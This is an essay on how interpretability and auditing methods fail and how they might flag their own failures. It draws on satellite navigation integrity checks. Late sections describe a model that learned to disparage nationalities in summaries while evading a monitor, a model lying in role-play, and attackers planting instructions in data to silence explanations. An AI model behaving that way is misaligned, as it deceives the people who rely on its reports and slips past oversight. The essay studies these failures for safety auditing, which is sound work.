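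One attention head in GPT-2 finds the right name and copies it to the output whether that name comes first or second, but it receives different information in each case. Earlier components mark the name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, while the head relies on looser cues about the sentence's structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. Miller and colleagues had also found that the original circuit scored higher when the right name came second, which is further evidence that the order matters.

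The claim that this head copies the name therefore holds for both orders, but a claim about how it finds the name may hold for only one. Averaging over all the prompts may produce a circuit that combines two mechanisms and describes neither accurately.

### A neuron with three meanings

In other cases a finding disappears on new inputs because it described the original dataset rather than the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of a neuron by reading the ten sentences that activated it most. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date, and in novels to people taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

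They studied 25 neurons in this way and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also both saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so finding a pattern easily was not evidence that the neuron itself had a special meaning.

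Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar meanings close together, and sentences from the same dataset in the same region. The sentences farthest in any direction within one dataset are often close together, so they have something in common, but the farthest sentences in another dataset are different.

Some meanings did carry over. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of the neuron–word pairs they tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. The pattern held in both datasets for 7.4% of pairs. They advise checking every interpretation on several datasets, which is easy to do and would have immediately exposed the mistake about neuron 221.

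### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

SAE features might be expected to hold up better, because each is supposed to represent a single concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing an ordinary probe trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations with one that used only the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

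Researchers trained SAE probes and ordinary probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs. In three tasks they changed the language of the text. In others they altered people's names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, or used harder examples of grammar and logic. The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the SAE probes were relying on features that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific materials. They had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the most relevant. AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, rose by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a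 task about logical entailment, so irrelevant features were part of the problem.

A feature that seems relevant can also fail. A feature that responds to living rooms in English text might not respond to the same idea in French, and a reader couldn't tell this from its label. Eight tasks and one SAE are too few to show where such probes stop working, but they do show that a readable label doesn't guarantee a probe will work on new inputs.

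### Searching for the worst paraphrase

All these tests use particular inputs that somebody chose, and a worse input may exist that nobody tried. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for the worst case directly. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and recorded which 20 features of an SAE or transcoder were most active at that word. Then they paraphrased the sentence at three levels:

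- A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the chosen word with a synonym.
- A medium paraphrase replaces all the content words before it.
- A major paraphrase is a full rewording by a language model, which keeps only the chosen word.

Each figure in the table is again a Jaccard index, measuring the overlap between the original top 20 features and the new ones at the layer where it was lowest.

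| | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two remain. The transcoder did better than the SAE in GPT-2 but worse in Gemma, so neither is more robust in general.

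Ladner and Althoff found these overlaps by searching ranges of activations, not by comparing actual reworded sentences. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of its paraphrases, noted the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, and searched the whole box between those limits. If two paraphrases gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which neither paraphrase produced. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so most of a box may correspond to no sentence.

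The main example has the same limitation. It starts with a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" using equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology. The search found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on them might let the request through. The box was built from harmless changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the example doesn't show that any such change by itself would remove the features.

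Some of the change may also come from the model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and if the model treats the new sentence differently, an accurate SAE should show different features. High overlap can also be misleading, because an SAE that always activated the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 but give no information about the input.

### Closing in on the boundary from both sides

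Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely an SAE or transcoder follows the model. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations *H* if, for every **h** in *H*,

max*ᵢ* |*hᵢ* − SAE(**h**)*ᵢ*| ≤ δ.

In words, the SAE's reconstruction is never off by more than δ in any coordinate. For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and the output of the layer it replaces. This extends the earlier condition, that the error must not exceed the tolerance, to every point in *H*.

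The smallest δ that works is usually too hard to calculate, but researchers can bound it from both sides. The largest error found in a search for bad inputs is a lower bound, and a proof gives an upper bound.

For example, suppose a layer computes max(0, *x*), its replacement computes *x*/2, and *x* can be anything from −1 to 1. The error is |*x*|/2, so the largest error is 0.5. A search that includes *x* = 0.8 finds an error of 0.4. A crude proof uses only the ranges of the two outputs, which are 0 to 1 for the layer and −0.5 to 0.5 for the replacement, and concludes that the error is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too cautious, because it allows the two outputs to come from different values of *x*. In a better proof, the layer's output is expressed as *x*/2 plus a remainder between 0 and 0.5. The *x*/2 then cancels, which gives a bound of 0.5. Together, the search and the better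 proof show that the largest error is between 0.4 and 0.5, so a user who can accept an error of 0.5 can safely use the replacement for these inputs.

Ladner and Althoff's verifier works in the second way, using a straight line and a remainder for each feature. The table gives their median results for an SAE on an early layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

| Paraphrase | Error found by search | Error limit by proof |
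|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The gap grows from a factor of four to a factor of ten. This SAE keeps only its 32 most active features out of about 131,000, and the proof has to allow for every feature that might be among them. About 5,300 features are uncertain in this way under minor paraphrases, and nearly all are under major ones. A user who can accept an error of 1 knows that the SAE is good enough for a typical sentence under medium paraphrases, but can't tell from this evidence whether it is good enough under major ones.

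In GPT-2, both the errors found by the search and the proven limits on error grew in later layers. The growth in the errors found shows that the later layers really are worse, and that the proofs aren't merely giving looser limits.

### What the proofs guarantee so far

The same approach can show which features will stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value in the box. In the middle of GPT-2, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test, even after Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE to make it more robust. The others may stay in the top 20 under every real paraphrase, but nobody has proved that they do.

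The retraining penalised the SAE for the whole range of errors it could make within each box. This lowered the proven error limit by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. However, the median limit was still about 50, for boxes with a typical radius of only 0.7. The retrained SAE was also worse than the original on inputs that barely change, with a median limit of about 30 compared with 11 at a radius of 0.01. A user who never expects unusual wording might be better off without the retraining.

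The guarantees also start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from the activations of paraphrases they have run, so they don't prove that the box contains the activations of every other paraphrase. A user would need to check new activations separately. Removing this gap requires a proof that tracks the whole set of possible inputs from the first layer onwards. At each layer, the tracked set has to include some combinations of activations that can't occur, and the next layer spreads these out further, until the set is too large to prove anything useful about the features.

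The proposal is to prove each layer separately and then show that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five in the middle of GPT-2, and making them larger raises the error limit. In a separate test, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained SAE's median error limit from 95 to about 18,000.

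In a post from a 2023 research programme, Dana predicted that researchers would probably never have proofs that interpretability tools generalise. Ladner and Althoff's proofs cover every activation close to those of known sentences, but no others, so they don't contradict this prediction.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of a network to prove how accurate it is. They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each give about 16.8 million inputs, few enough for a computer to prove the accuracy by checking them all. Checking every input requires no understanding of the network, but the number of inputs grows 64-fold with each extra number in the list.

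A good explanation makes the proof shorter because it shows which inputs can share one argument. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to use the worst-case error. A short proof that still guarantees high accuracy is therefore evidence that the explanation captures most of what matters. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

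The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their total would typically be about 0.1 in size, but if we don't know how they are related, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Large language models have far more such terms. In a follow-up from the same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to small networks that learn to combine permutations, and could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for a little under half of the networks they trained.

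## How can a method detect its own failure?

Proofs like Ladner and Althoff's bound a method's error in advance, but only for inputs close to ones already examined. A user with an unfamiliar input still needs to know whether the result is sound. Some instruments check each of their own readings and withhold any that fail. Aircraft satellite navigation receivers are among the best-developed examples.

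### Satellite navigation

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. The receiver has four unknowns (its three coordinates and the error in its own clock), so it needs four satellites. With exactly four, it can find a position that fits all the signals perfectly even if one of them is badly wrong. A one-microsecond error in a satellite's clock changes the calculated distance by 300 metres. On 1 January 2004, the clock on one GPS satellite failed, and the satellite kept broadcasting for nearly three hours before its controllers marked it as unusable.

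A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect such a fault, because five distances rarely fit a single position unless all of them are right. With a sixth, it can usually identify the bad signal and drop it. The receiver finds the position that best fits the measured distances, then calculates the residuals, the gaps between those distances and the distances from the satellites to that position. If the residuals are larger than ordinary noise would explain, it raises an alarm.

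A simplified example shows how this leads to a bound on the error. Suppose a receiver only needs its position along a straight road. It averages four signals, each of which gives that position with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the signals give 2, −4, 3 and 39 metres, the average is 10 metres. Leaving out the last signal changes the average to 0.3 metres, a shift of nearly 10 metres. Noise alone would produce shifts with a standard deviation of only 1.4 metres, so the last signal is almost certainly faulty.

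A smaller fault could pass this test. Suppose the alarm sounds only if leaving out a signal shifts the average by more than five standard deviations, or 7.2 metres. If one signal is faulty and the alarm stays silent, the average of the other three is still almost certainly within 14.4 metres of the truth, which is five times the standard deviation of its noise (2.9 metres). The average of all four signals is at most 7.2 metres further off, so its error is at most about 22 metres. This bound is called the protection level. It rises to about 28 metres with three signals and about 43 with two. With only one signal, the receiver has no other signal to compare it with, so it has no bound.

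The alert limit is the largest error the user can accept. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver withdraws its position, even though the position may be accurate. With an alert limit of 40 metres, the receiver on the road would give a position with three signals but not with two.

International aviation standards set the alert limit according to what the aircraft is doing. For a basic runway approach, the horizontal limit is 556 metres and the warning must come within 10 seconds. For an approach that guides the aircraft down to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground, the vertical limit is 35 metres and the warning must come within 6 seconds, which requires extra ground stations to monitor the satellites. If the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time, the position counts as hazardously misleading information. For the more demanding approach,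 the standards allow this at most twice in ten million approaches.

The standards also require that the receiver's own check miss at most one in 1,000 of the faults that push the error past the limit. If such faults occur at most once in 10,000 hours, pilots will get a dangerously wrong position without a warning at most once in 10 million hours.

### Control lines and certificates

A rapid test for an infection such as COVID-19 has a built-in check for failure. Liquid from the sample carries labelled antibodies along a strip. A test line captures them if the virus is present, and a control line further along captures them either way. If no control line appears, the liquid didn't flow properly or the antibodies have degraded, and the user should discard the result. But the control line still appears if the user swabbed badly and collected no virus, because a control can only reveal failures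 that affect it too. Many laboratory tests guard against bad swabs by also looking for a human gene, which any properly taken swab should contain.

A certifying algorithm outputs a proof with each answer, and a much simpler program can check that proof. Suppose the algorithm reports that 3 is the largest number that divides both 114 and 51, and gives the equation 9 × 51 − 4 × 114 = 3 as part of its proof. The checker confirms that 3 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 114 and 51 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 3, so no larger answer is possible. If a bug made the algorithm answer 1, it couldn't supply a matching equation, because every sum or difference of multiples of 114 and 51 is a multiple of 3. A working checker therefore catches every wrong answer. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are the nearest equivalent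 in interpretability, but so far they cover only very small networks.

### When checks fail together

The calculation for the road assumes that at most one signal is faulty. If all four were 500 metres too high, they would still agree perfectly, and the protection level would still be 22 metres. An attacker can do this to a real receiver by broadcasting a consistent set of fake satellite signals.

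Air France flight 447 had three speed sensors so that the failure of one would not matter. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked all three at nearly the same time. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost reliable speed readings for about a minute, then let the aircraft stall. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

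This was a common-cause failure. The sensors had the same design and met the same ice, so having three gave little protection. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion flights. If 5% of the failures come from a cause that affects all three, all three will fail together once in 20,000 flights.

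The consistency check worked on flight 447 because the sensors iced up unevenly and their readings diverged. But on an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, had frozen at nearly the same position. Their readings agreed, so the computers kept using them, and the automatic protection against stalling did not work. The frozen thermometers in Lapland had misled Hellant in the same way.

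Withholding a reading can also do harm. Flight 447's computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The aircraft stalled so deeply that the measured speed fell below that, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A monitor that has stopped working must therefore look different from one that has found no problem.

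### What a missing warning is worth

The most important fact about a self-check is how often it gives a warning when the reading is wrong. Let *w* be that rate, *f* the rate of false alarms on correct readings, and *e* the share of all readings that are wrong. Among the readings without a warning, the share that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *w*) / [*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a fifth of readings are wrong and a tenth of the correct ones trigger a false alarm. If the check catches half of the wrong readings, about 12% of the readings without a warning are wrong. If it catches 99.9%, as the satellite standard requires, the figure falls to about 0.03%. Several interpretability methods produce something that could serve as a warning, but researchers have measured *w* for only a few of them.

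### Error nodes in circuit tracing

The most developed example is circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how a language model produces one particular word (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer of the model and helps reproduce the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder replaces the neurons that process each token but not the attention heads. With 10 million features, it matched a small 18-layer model's next token on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

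To study a single prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back into the graph as error nodes, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. An error node influences other nodes, but the graph doesn't explain where its value came from, and nobody can interpret it. If a graph has many important error nodes, readers can see that it leaves much of the computation unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. For both, they scale the strengths of the arrows into each node to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node,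 and the feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

The table compares the cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
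| Ordinary transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The replacement score falls with every step in a path because error nodes contribute at each one. If each step keeps 0.80 of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.60, and if each keeps 0.78, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. Both results are close to the reported scores. The cross-layer transcoder therefore seems to score higher mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because it keeps more influence at each step.

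A shorter path may also be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder moves them all into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does go through those steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph describes it less faithfully, despite its better score.

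A reader can recognize some failures from the error nodes in a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so they could not tell what had triggered the model's refusal.

Other failures don't affect the scores. The method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so missing attention mechanisms don't count as errors. In one example, the model chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss the cause when a model invents an answer because an "I can't answer" feature was suppressed.

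The labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues studied a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They first looked only at examples of text and mistook it for a feature that represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test every possible sum, which nobody can do for a feature related to refusing requests. Correcting the label would not have changed either score.

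In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. But whether a graph is satisfying doesn't determine whether it is correct. Ameisen and colleagues used the scores to flag prompts that the method handled poorly. Neither paper reports how often a low score accompanied a wrong explanation, so *w* is unknown.

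### Reconstruction error

Every SAE reading also comes with a possible warning of failure, which is the error left after subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation. A large error shows that the SAE's features do not fully describe the activation, but a small error is less informative.

Suppose a model represents any dog with the direction **d**, and a golden retriever with **d** + **g**. An SAE could learn one feature for **d** and another for **g**, and activate both for a golden retriever. But SAEs are trained to use as few active features as possible, so it might instead learn **d** and **d** + **g**, which requires only one active feature for a golden retriever. The "dog" feature is then inactive for golden retrievers, so a user who relies on it to find dogs will miss them. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Ameisen and colleagues mention that it can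 produce features like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because the SAE still reconstructs golden retrievers perfectly.

Studies by Korznikov and colleagues and by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found good reconstructions alongside poor features in artificial data, but they compared whole SAEs. A self-check has to work on individual readings, so the relevant test is whether the activations with the largest remainders are also the ones for which the SAE shows the wrong features. This would be easy to test on artificial activations, but nobody seems to have published the result.

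### Agreement among explainers

Because language models both describe SAE features and score the descriptions, an error can pass through both stages unnoticed. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for disagreement. Three language models each described 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B. Three scores measured whether each description distinguished text that activated the feature from text that didn't, one using exact tokens, one using whole passages, and one using similarity of meaning.

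To measure agreement, the system splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1. A phrase counts fully if its group includes phrases from all three models, half if it includes phrases from two, and not at all if it includes phrases from only one. Suppose two models describe a feature only as "missing items", while the third adds "legal citations". The three matching phrases have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the agreement score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

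Three interpretability researchers used the system to sort features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy", which means that the feature activates on text with no common pattern. Kim and colleagues compared these judgements with a simple rule based only on the scores, using 233 features that at least one researcher had examined. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. It flagged some problem with the other 42%, but correctly identified only 10% of all the noisy features as noisy. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the well-explained features.

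These figures are a rough estimate of *w*. The correct labels came from one of the system's developers, with help from a language model, and Kim and colleagues stress that they are not independent ground truth. The system also directed the researchers towards ambiguous features, so the rule might do better on a random sample. Even so, the rule is a weak check, because it missed more than half of the worst features.

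In sessions where a classifier extended their judgements to features they had not examined, the researchers identified 67–87% of the noisy features but accepted only 55–75% of the well-explained ones. Their manual labels matched the reference much better than the classifier's did. Pooling all three researchers' work improved the results considerably, mostly because manual labels replaced the classifier's. Replacing those labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, whereas majority votes on features that several people had examined added only nine.

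It is less clear how well agreement among the language models indicates that a description is correct. In their main results, Kim and colleagues do not report how often the models disagreed when their descriptions were wrong. The models may also fail for the same reasons, since they learned from similar text and described the same features from examples of when each feature was active. One of the models, Llama, also did the scoring. Kim and colleagues added the scores because they recognised that agreement may reflect shared biases. They also found that agreement could mislead a person. One researcher read the models' shared description before looking at the examples, and later had to reverse three judgements.

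Checking features one at a time misses some errors. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. This was another case of something like absorption. Both descriptions were accurate, and a researcher saw the problem only when the system displayed the two features side by side.

### A monitor that needs no correct answers

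A deployed model's users often don't know the correct answers until much later, if at all. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore built a run-time monitor that uses only three signals, all available immediately: how different new inputs are from the training data, how much the model's explanations have changed, and how uncertain its predictions are. They tested it on their Telegram task and on a similar task, predicting which Reddit posts about climate will get a strong response.

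As the inputs changed over time, the Telegram model's error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.35 and the Reddit model's from 0.15 to 0.35. The monitor's rank correlation with the true error was 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they rest on so few data points. The Reddit data have one point per year from 2019 to 2023, and five points in random order would reach 0.90 about 4% of the time. With the five or six months of Telegram data, a random order would reach 0.60 about 12–18% of the time. A monitor that just counted the months since training would also have tracked a steadily rising error. The paper claims that the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead, but the reported run covers four years after training, and the monitor estimated each period's error only after receiving that period's inputs.

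A better test is whether the monitor can pick out individual errors. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of messages that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Out of 1,000 messages, that means 161 errors in the 700 it answered, compared with 290 if it had answered them all. The 300 withheld messages therefore contained 129 of the errors, or 44%, whereas withholding messages at random would have caught 30%. The figure for Reddit is 41%. If the models answer only half of the inputs, the monitor catches 67% of the errors on Telegram and 64% on Reddit, compared with 50% by chance. The monitor is therefore useful, but well below the satellite standard.

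The monitor also warns about wrong predictions rather than wrong explanations. One of its signals is a change in the explanations, but an explanation that was wrong from the start can stay the same for years. A dormant mechanism can also leave every explanation of ordinary inputs unchanged, as happened with the trigger phrase in the small language model.

### Methods that answer in words

Some newer methods describe a system's internal state in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues discuss one called LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Such a method could include a confidence level with each answer, which users would probably find easier to interpret than a reconstruction error.

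Good calibration alone doesn't make stated confidence a useful warning. Suppose a method gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. Another method might report 95% confidence for 80 answers, of which four are wrong, and 20% confidence for the other 20, of which 16 are wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who rejects answers with less than 50% confidence will catch 16 of the 20 errors.

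Calibration can also deteriorate when conditions change. In Shakhovska and colleagues' main Telegram experiment, the share of predictions that were both confident and wrong rose from 2% to 9% within a few months. In another experiment, they combined a model that used the text of Reddit posts with one that used data about the author and community, then corrupted the text. Giving more weight to the more confident model produced an error rate of 0.45, the same as a simple average, because the text model stayed confident. When the weights also depended on how unusual each input was, the error rate fell to 0.31. These models made predictions, but a language model that describes activations could have the same problem.

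No published study seems to have measured whether the confidence of such methods is calibrated on networks with known mechanisms. The closest evidence comes from *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), which tested language models at explaining the actions of a system that estimated electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation to match. At each step, a language model received the system's estimate, the latest observation and the chosen action, and explained the action in one sentence.

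Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the observations for ten steps, which shifted the system's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. Three language models wrote a total of 30 explanations during those steps, and none mentioned that anything might be wrong. In one, GPT-4o described the system's reaction to a false observation as a routine response to rising demand.

If the 30 explanations were independent, this result would put *w* below about 10%, but they all came from the same ten steps. The system's normal error was about 403 megawatts, so the shift may have been too small for anyone to notice. Raval and colleagues did not try a larger shift or check whether a simple statistical test would have caught this one. Their prompt told the language models to focus on practical implications and "not the math". The explanations described the system's estimate correctly, although they failed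 to warn about the sensor.

In a second test, the system had chosen to change generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner had a better option. Each language model explained 20 such actions, and between 80% and 95% of the explanations defended the action as sensible. Here too the prompt raised the rates by implying that the action had been correct, so Raval and colleagues treat them as upper limits. They also found that an attacker could influence the explanations by hiding instructions in the data, which means an attacker might be able to stop a model that does notice problems from reporting them.

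### Testing an explanation's own predictions

A circuit-tracing graph yields many predictions that researchers can check on the original model, and mismatches could reveal failures as a satellite receiver's residuals do. If the graph shows that one feature strongly activates another, switching off the first should weaken the second. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence in the graph and the actual effect of switching it off.

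Researchers made the same change in the original model and in the graph's version of it, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged much more over further layers. Claims about a long chain of steps would therefore fail such a test more often than claims about neighbouring layers. To set a fair threshold for flagging a failure, researchers need to know how large the mismatches are when an explanation is right.

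The checks published with graphs are usually more lenient. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features at once, looked only at whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the change had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure can guarantee part of the agreement, because it holds the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values. Any direct effects there must match the graph, so checking them has a *w* of zero. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

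Satellite receivers also have an advantage over interpretability methods, because engineers know that all good signals must fit one position and have measured how much noise to expect. An explanation can fit every intervention tried so far and still be wrong about the next one, as in the network with two paths. Several explanations might even pass the same test for the same reason, like the frozen sensors off Perpignan.

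Researchers can still measure *w* where they have planted the mechanism. They would run a method many times on networks with known circuits, sort the readings into right and wrong, and count how many in each group triggered a warning at different thresholds. The 29-out-of-29 rule would then apply to the wrong readings. To match the satellite standard of 99.9%, about 3,000 wrong readings would all have to trigger a warning.

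## What may be concluded when a method finds nothing wrong?

When a method passes its own checks and finds no harmful mechanism in a network, the network may be harmless, or the method may have missed something. How much the result should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the method was to find a harmful mechanism if there was one.

### The arithmetic of a clean reading

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the network contains a harmful mechanism, *d* the probability that the method detects the mechanism if it is there, and *f* the probability of a false alarm on a harmless network. We can then calculate the probability that a harmful mechanism is present after a clean reading in the same way as the share of wrong readings among those without a warning.

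If *p* = 10% and *f* = 5%, then 100 of 1,000 such networks are harmful. A method that detects 90% of the harmful networks passes the other 10, along with 855 of the 900 harmless ones. So 10 of the 865 clean readings are wrong, or about 1.2%. The table gives the results for other detection rates.

| Detection rate | Probability of harm after a clean reading | Probability of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
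| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 55% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the method is as likely to raise an alarm on a harmless network as on a harmful one, so the auditor learns nothing from either result. An alarm from a method that detects 20% of harmful mechanisms is still useful because it triples the probability of harm, but the absence of an alarm lowers that probability by only 1.4 percentage points.

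The final probability also depends on the auditor's starting estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 1% would end at about 0.8% after a clean reading from the 20% method. That is lower than 1.2%, but the test reduced the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Developers would therefore help readers more by publishing *d* and *f* than a final probability.

The right value of *d* is the detection rate on the curve at the size or strength of the mechanism the auditor is worried about, but often she doesn't know that size or strength. Suppose she thinks a harmful mechanism is equally likely to be an easy one, which the method detects 90% of the time, or a hard one, which it detects 20% of the time. The average rate is 55%, so a clean reading leaves a 5% risk. About 89% of that risk comes from hard mechanisms, so she would gain more from a different method that can find those than from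 running the same one again.

If a model has a 10% risk of containing a harmful mechanism and a method finds nothing, the remaining risk would be 5.4% at AuditBench's success rate on the easier group of models (51.3%) and 8.3% at its rate on the hardest (22.2%). Both figures assume a false alarm rate of 5%, which nobody measured. To bring the risk down to 0.1%, a method would have to detect about 99.1% of harmful mechanisms, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 350 planted mechanisms without a miss.

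### Why deception detectors are hard to test

For some targets, researchers can't yet measure the detection rate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that the field lacks the examples needed to test such a detector, ones that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

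One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads by strategy or by reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning how to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of criticising some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question. Until then, nobody knows whether a detector should flag the model.

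Role-play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must hide a security breach from the US President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, told the President that everything was secure, but surrounded the lie with novelistic descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this response dishonest, though it looks more like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users. They acknowledge that asking the question may have drawn Gemini's attention to how artificial the prompts were.

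A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen."

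Wrong labels can make the measured detection rate too low or too high. Suppose 40% of the examples labelled deceptive are really role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would score only 60%, while a detector that recognised only role-play would score 40% despite detecting no strategic deception.

### Stand-ins for real deception

Researchers have proposed several substitutes, such as testing whether a detector flags statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic lies, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, as may have happened in the loan summaries.

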